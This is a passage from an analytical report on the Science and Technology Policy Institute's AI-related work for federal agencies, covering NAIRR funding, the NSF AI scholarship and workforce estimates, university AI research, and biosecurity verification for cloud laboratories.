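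| Operator | Independent entity, about $60 million a year | San Diego and Texas centres, $35 million over five years |
| Computing and data | $750 million in federal funding every two years | Resources from NSF, 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners |
| Use | 50,000 people at first, 150,000 at full capacity | More than 800 research projects and about 6,000 students since 2024 |
| Protected data | NAIRR-Secure | NAIRR Secure, led by NIH and the Department of Energy |

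The structure is fairly close to the plan, but the operator will get an average of $7 million a year, less than an eighth of what the Task Force proposed. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because NSF pays for some related work separately. One such project will build a national data network that connects to NAIRR, according to CHTC (2026). The $35 million is for coordination, user support and a portal, so the computing has to come from other sources.

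During the pilot, companies supplied much of the computing. Nvidia committed $30 million in support, including $24 million worth of computing on its platform, and Microsoft committed $20 million in cloud credits. Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. In 2022, STPI's researchers had listed greater reliance on commercial providers as a drawback of using them. Donated computing has the same drawback, and the donor can also decide not to renew it.

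NAIRR has had far fewer users than the 50,000 the Task Force hoped to serve initially. Bruch counts about 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years. Even if each team had ten members, adding the students would still leave the total well short of the target. But the plan assumed about $440 million a year, so the shortfall does not mean that researchers didn't want NAIRR.

NSF has also dropped the Task Force's goal of increasing the diversity of people in AI, which the plan had made an explicit duty of the operating entity. NSF's current goals for NAIRR are to speed up discovery, expand the AI workforce, increase capacity, and advance "AI interpretability, security and trust". The change fits the administration's wider policy. Government Executive reports that in April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants that a government review had judged too focused on diversity, equity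 and inclusion.

Some of the people who helped plan NAIRR are now helping to run it. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, and Michael Norman, a professor at UC San Diego, both sat on the Task Force. Frank Würthwein, the operations centre's director, was one of the experts who briefed members on governance in August 2021. The overlap is not very surprising, since few American institutions have run shared computing on this scale, and NSF chose the two centres after an open call for proposals. But it let the Task Force's ideas reach today's NAIRR more directly than they could through STPI's background papers.

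## Studies of the AI workforce, universities and emerging technologies

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told NSF to study whether the government should pay for students' AI degrees in return for a period of public service. It also told NSF to study which universities produce significant AI research and what enables them to do it. NSF asked STPI to research both questions.

NSF published a long report on the first question, so outsiders can examine the methods and figures in some detail, which is rarely possible with STPI's work.

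### The AI scholarship study

The scholarship was modeled on CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, through which NSF has paid for cybersecurity degrees since 2001. In return, graduates work for the government for as long as they held the award. Congress asked whether the government needed a similar program for AI, and whether it could run one.

NSF asked STPI to study the federal AI workforce, universities' capacity to produce AI graduates, and the need for a scholarship. STPI briefed NSF on preliminary findings on 20 September 2023, according to STPI's annual report for that year. It then wrote a report on each subject and helped NSF develop its own report, which went to Congress in May 2024. NSF (2024) acknowledges STPI's "background research" but does not identify which passages or calculations rest on it. STPI probably did much of the workforce analysis, but the published figures are NSF's.

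The government did not know how many AI workers it had, because its personnel records sort people by occupation and AI work is spread across many of them. The researchers therefore estimated the number from adverts posted on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, between January 2022 and October 2023. They calculated the share of adverts in each occupation that contained an AI keyword, then multiplied it by the number of people already in that occupation. For example, they estimated that about 1,287 of the 93,377 staff in information technology management were AI workers, as were 148 of the 322 people classed as data scientists.

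Across all civilian occupations, this came to 7,434 people. The researchers had no comparable adverts for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, so they adjusted the civilian share and applied it to those workers, which added 3,010. The total of 10,444 is about three in every thousand federal workers. NSF treats it as the low end of a range that goes up to 16,809.

The researchers projected how many AI workers the government would have to hire in 2028 by adding expected workforce growth to the number of people likely to leave. Their moderate scenario uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' growth forecast for data scientists across the U.S. economy. The accelerated scenario assumes that the federal AI workforce will double in five years.

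| Civilian AI hires needed in 2028 | Moderate growth (17.6% in five years) | Accelerated growth (100% in five years) |
|---|---|---|
| All hires | 726–1,082 | 2,304–3,437 |
| Hires at grades open to recent graduates | 393–586 | 1,248–1,861 |
| Of these, with a master's degree | 188–281 | 599–893 |
| Of these, with a doctorate | 75–112 | 237–354 |

NSF found 169 AI programmes at 118 institutions at the start of 2024. More than half of the programmes were at universities in the top category for research activity, which make up 3.4% of American institutions. No historically Black college or university offered a degree or certificate in AI, though two offered a minor or concentration.

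Graduates were harder to count because universities use the official code for AI degrees inconsistently. Federal statistics showed only 37 AI doctorates in the 2021–22 academic year, while an annual survey of North American computing departments found 436 doctorates with an AI speciality. For bachelor's degrees, the researchers assumed that 10% to 25% of computer science students chose an AI concentration where one existed, which gives about 1,100 to 2,800 graduates a year.

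NSF concluded that the government needed the scholarship, universities needed help to teach more AI, and the country needed fellowships for graduate students. It expected far fewer people with AI master's degrees and doctorates to enter federal service than were needed.

### How reliable the estimates are, and how fast they age

The method uses adverts for new jobs to describe existing staff. Agencies hiring in 2022 and 2023 probably asked for AI skills more often than they had when they recruited those staff, so the estimate may be too high. NSF says the keyword search probably missed some relevant adverts, which would make the estimate too low. Only asking the workers themselves would show which error is larger.

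The split by degree is even weaker. The researchers took it from the few hundred federal data scientists and applied it to every AI hire. But managers at federal and national laboratories told them that 25% to 70% of their AI staff had doctorates, while other agencies were hiring at every degree level.

NSF predicted the shortfall by comparing demand with the number of graduates who would join the government if past patterns continued, and few have joined in the past. The 436 doctorates in the 2022 survey were about four to six times the number the government would need in 2028 under the moderate scenario. Many of those graduates were not American citizens or permanent residents, but the comparison suggests that much of the problem is attracting people to government. A scholarship with a service requirement addresses that directly. Better pay or faster hiring might too, since interviewees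 complained about low pay and slow hiring.

The interviews provide only modest support for the scholarship. Five of the 11 university interviewees said it would be an important incentive for their students to work for the government, and four said it could attract students to their programmes. The others may not have disagreed, since people in loosely structured interviews often don't raise a point. But universities would receive the money, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the scholarship is needed. The 22 federal and FFRDC staff interviewed were better placed to describe obstacles to hiring, although NSF rightly warns that they do not represent the whole government.

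IDA, STPI's parent, also had a small interest in the answer because it operates FFRDCs. FFRDCs and their operators posted more than 3,000 AI job adverts a year, about three times as many as the government, and NSF counted them as possible employers for scholarship graduates. NSF could have mentioned IDA's interest in its report.

NSF and CSET, the think tank at Georgetown, also disagree about why universities struggle to teach more AI. NSF identified hiring and keeping faculty as the main barrier and proposed doctoral fellowships to increase the supply. CSET found evidence that universities had not created enough new faculty posts to keep up with students' interest. If CSET is right, training more potential professors will do little unless universities also find the money to employ them.

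The headcount has aged quickly because NSF's data predate President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which started a federal hiring drive. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* finds that agencies' adoption of AI accelerated significantly over three years, though shortages of skilled staff are among the things still holding it back. Both of NSF's scenarios assume a growing AI workforce, so they are little help in planning for a period when the government is cutting staff. The complaints about pay and slow hiring should stay relevant longer than the numbers, because they depend on civil service rules that change slowly.

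The Department of Labor asked the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) to explore quicker ways of tracking skills, including ones that use AI. As a test case, STPI looked at the workforce needed to build a base on the Moon, and it ran a pilot study of AI-enabled platforms for labour data, according to its fiscal 2024 annual report. Such platforms could update estimates every month, which may help a little, but those that rely on job adverts would still measure what employers ask for rather than what their staff do.

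### What came of the scholarship study

In April 2024, a month before NSF's report reached Congress, a White House task force on AI hiring recommended an AI scholarship, if funds were available. NSF extended its existing CyberCorps programme rather than creating a separate one. Its call for proposals for 2026 explains that the programme, renamed the CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service, now also covers AI in cybersecurity and the security of AI systems. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's guide, *CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service (CyberAI SFS)*, the programme draws its legal authority from both the older cybersecurity law and the AI scholarship provision.

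NSF made the first awards under the new name to 14 universities, including Arizona State, Texas A&M and Vanderbilt. The news site MeriTalk dates the announcement to 28 July 2026. None of the 14 is a historically Black institution.

This outcome resembles a suggestion in the 2024 report that the programme begin with the overlap between AI and cybersecurity and expand later. But that suggestion appears in NSF's assessment of feasibility, which was not one of the three subjects NSF had given STPI. The new programme is also narrower than the needs interviewees described. People from three agencies mentioned expertise in AI and cybersecurity, while people from eight wanted staff who understood AI policy or governance, including ethics and civil rights.

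NSF relied heavily on the record of CyberCorps, which it called critical to cybersecurity education. There was little independent evidence for this. Crawford (2024) noted in *The Core of Federal Cyber Talent* that there was minimal public research on the programme despite its age. GAO, Congress's audit agency, has called for better information on which federal cyber workforce schemes work.

STPI analysed a survey of AI workers and their supervisors for the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, which in April 2024 published a list of the skills needed for AI jobs. In March 2025, NSF followed up its report with a workshop on teaching AI across disciplines, which STPI helped to organise. *Building Educational Capacity in AI Across Disciplines* (Grumbling, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the discussion. Emily Grumbling, an STPI researcher, had also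 helped to brief the NAIRR task force in 2022.

The workshop summary is one of the few recent STPI documents on AI with named authors and a public listing. IDA's *Enhancing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* mentions further work on AI workforce data and on strategy for building research capacity, but gives no titles or dates and does not identify which of IDA's three centres did the work.

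### Which universities do AI research, and why

For the second CHIPS Act study, STPI had to identify the universities that produce significant peer-reviewed AI research and what enables them to do so. NSF also wanted examples of how those universities had brought more kinds of people into AI research. STPI also had to map universities with similar advantages and suggest how other universities could gain those advantages.

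STPI analysed publication records, reviewed the literature, and interviewed university leaders and researchers. It also gathered public data on each institution's resources, faculty, enrolment and research funding. STPI describes these methods in its 2024 annual report but does not give a ranking, the number of interviews or any findings, or say what NSF did with the results.

Publication counts suit the first part of the task fairly well because they show which universities publish a lot, and citations give some idea of which papers other researchers use. But the results depend on what counts as an AI paper. A narrow definition would favour computer science departments, and a broad one would include medical schools that use standard AI tools. Much of the best AI research appears at conferences, which some publication databases cover poorly. Totals also favour large universities, so a small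 department with a few excellent researchers could be left off the list.

Finding out why some universities do well is much harder. If every leading university has a powerful computing centre, the centres may have led to the research, or the universities may have won the money for them because their researchers were already successful. Interviews can help establish which came first, but leaders of successful universities are likely to credit their own decisions and may not know that a less successful university did the same things.

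The best check would be to look for universities with the same resources that publish much less. STPI may have been able to do this, because NSF had asked it to find universities with similar enabling factors. If many of these universities produced little AI research, Congress would have reason to doubt that copying those factors elsewhere would work.

### The framework for critical technologies

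In an earlier project, NSF asked STPI for a general way to analyse technologies that matter to national security. NSF was taking part in an interagency committee developing a national security science and technology strategy. STPI used microelectronics, biotechnology and AI as test cases and delivered its final report in 2022.

According to the Science and Technology Policy Institute's annual report for that year, the framework has five elements, which serve as "inputs, outputs, and mechanisms" as a technology matures. IDA does not set out the AI case there, but it is fairly easy to see how the elements would apply:

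- **Knowledge** would include published research and practical know-how about training and testing models.
- **Workforce** would include researchers and engineers, and the faculty who train them.
- **Research infrastructure** would include large computing clusters and shared facilities such as NAIRR.
- **Support organisations** would include funders such as NSF and standards bodies such as NIST.
- **Building blocks** would presumably include chips, datasets and software tools.

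An element can be both an input and an output. A university laboratory, for example, uses existing knowledge, doctoral students and computing time to produce new knowledge and trained researchers. Some of those researchers become professors and train new students, while others join companies.

Paying for more doctorates may not relieve a shortage of AI professors if professors are leaving for companies with better computers, because new graduates may leave for the same reason. In that case, the White House might do more for the workforce by funding shared computing than by funding scholarships. An official who considered the workforce and computing separately could easily miss this.

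STPI also compared the three test cases and observed that differences in their research infrastructure affected each industry's structure and the risks to the United States. In AI, the link is probably the cost of computing, which leaves the country dependent on a few companies for its most capable models.

STPI designed the framework to help officials decide whether to consider intervening in a particular element, and it is useful for organising a discussion. But the public version, at least, has no method for measuring the elements or weighing them against each other, so two analysts could agree on all the connections in the example above and still disagree about whether to buy computers or fund students.

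### Seven technologies for NIST

Congress ordered a broader set of studies in the American COMPETE Act, which became law as part of a 2021 spending package. Congress told NIST to examine AI, the internet of things (everyday devices that connect to the internet), quantum computing, blockchain, advanced materials, unmanned delivery services and 3D printing. NIST asked STPI to do much of the groundwork.

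For each technology, STPI summarised which industries used it, which public-private partnerships promoted it, and which regulations, standards and federal agencies dealt with it. It also looked at risks to supply chains, threats from foreign actors and future trends. The work led to five broad areas for continued federal support:

- research infrastructure;
- public-private partnerships to bring technologies from the laboratory to the market;
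- clear standards;
- training for workers;
- protection against cyberattacks.

These areas are hard to object to, partly because the advice had to suit technologies as different as delivery drones and quantum computers. Such advice will be too general to settle a dispute about either. Four of the five areas also overlap with the elements of STPI's framework for critical technologies. The overlap may show that the framework captures what new technologies need, or only that the same institute was working on both projects at about the same time.

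NSF's scholarship report cites a recent NIST study of the state and economic impact of various technologies, very probably the one STPI did research for. NSF uses the study to support the claims that American AI needs more technical talent, that universities are losing faculty to industry, and that many AI graduate students could not take security-sensitive government jobs because they are not citizens. A member of Congress who read both reports might think the two agencies had reached the same conclusion independently. STPI did research for both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

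### Health services and automated laboratories

In September 2020, two offices of the Department of Health and Human Services asked STPI about emerging issues with AI in their field. STPI examined ten documents on AI ethics that federal agencies had published between 2018 and 2020, and surveyed AI activities across the government. It also analysed nine case studies to identify the benefits and risks of using AI in health and human services, and what helped or hindered its use. A final report combined the results and identified ways to promote responsible development.

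In its 2022 annual report, the Science and Technology Policy Institute does not include any of the findings or say how the department used them. Nine cases can reveal problems that officials had not thought of, but they are far too few to show how common those problems are. The ethics documents also came out before ChatGPT, so they are unlikely to have given much guidance on chatbots that answer patients' questions.

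STPI came closest to AI safety in a 2024 study of automated biology laboratories. In a cloud laboratory, scientists send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. A biofoundry uses similar automation to engineer organisms. Both can speed up useful research, but they could also let someone with little laboratory skill make something dangerous.

OSTP had approached the problem a year earlier, when it asked STPI about cloud laboratories and companies that sell made-to-order organisms. STPI interviewed the providers and wrote a memorandum on ways to improve biosecurity. OSTP then asked about one technical remedy, formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. Ordinary testing checks the program's results only on a sample of inputs.

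A specification for a cloud laboratory might require that the robots never start making a piece of DNA until a screening program has approved it. A successful proof would show that no sequence of commands could get around that step, whether the commands came from a careless scientist, a hacker or an AI system. This assumes that the computers and robots behave as they are modeled in the proof.

STPI used published literature and interviews with experts to summarise the opportunities for using formal verification in these laboratories and the obstacles to adopting it. Its annual report does not list the obstacles, but one follows from the method. The proof would show that the laboratory always runs the screening program, but not that the program can recognise every dangerous sequence. To prove that, someone would first have to define "dangerous" precisely enough for the specification, and biologists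 cannot yet reliably predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do.
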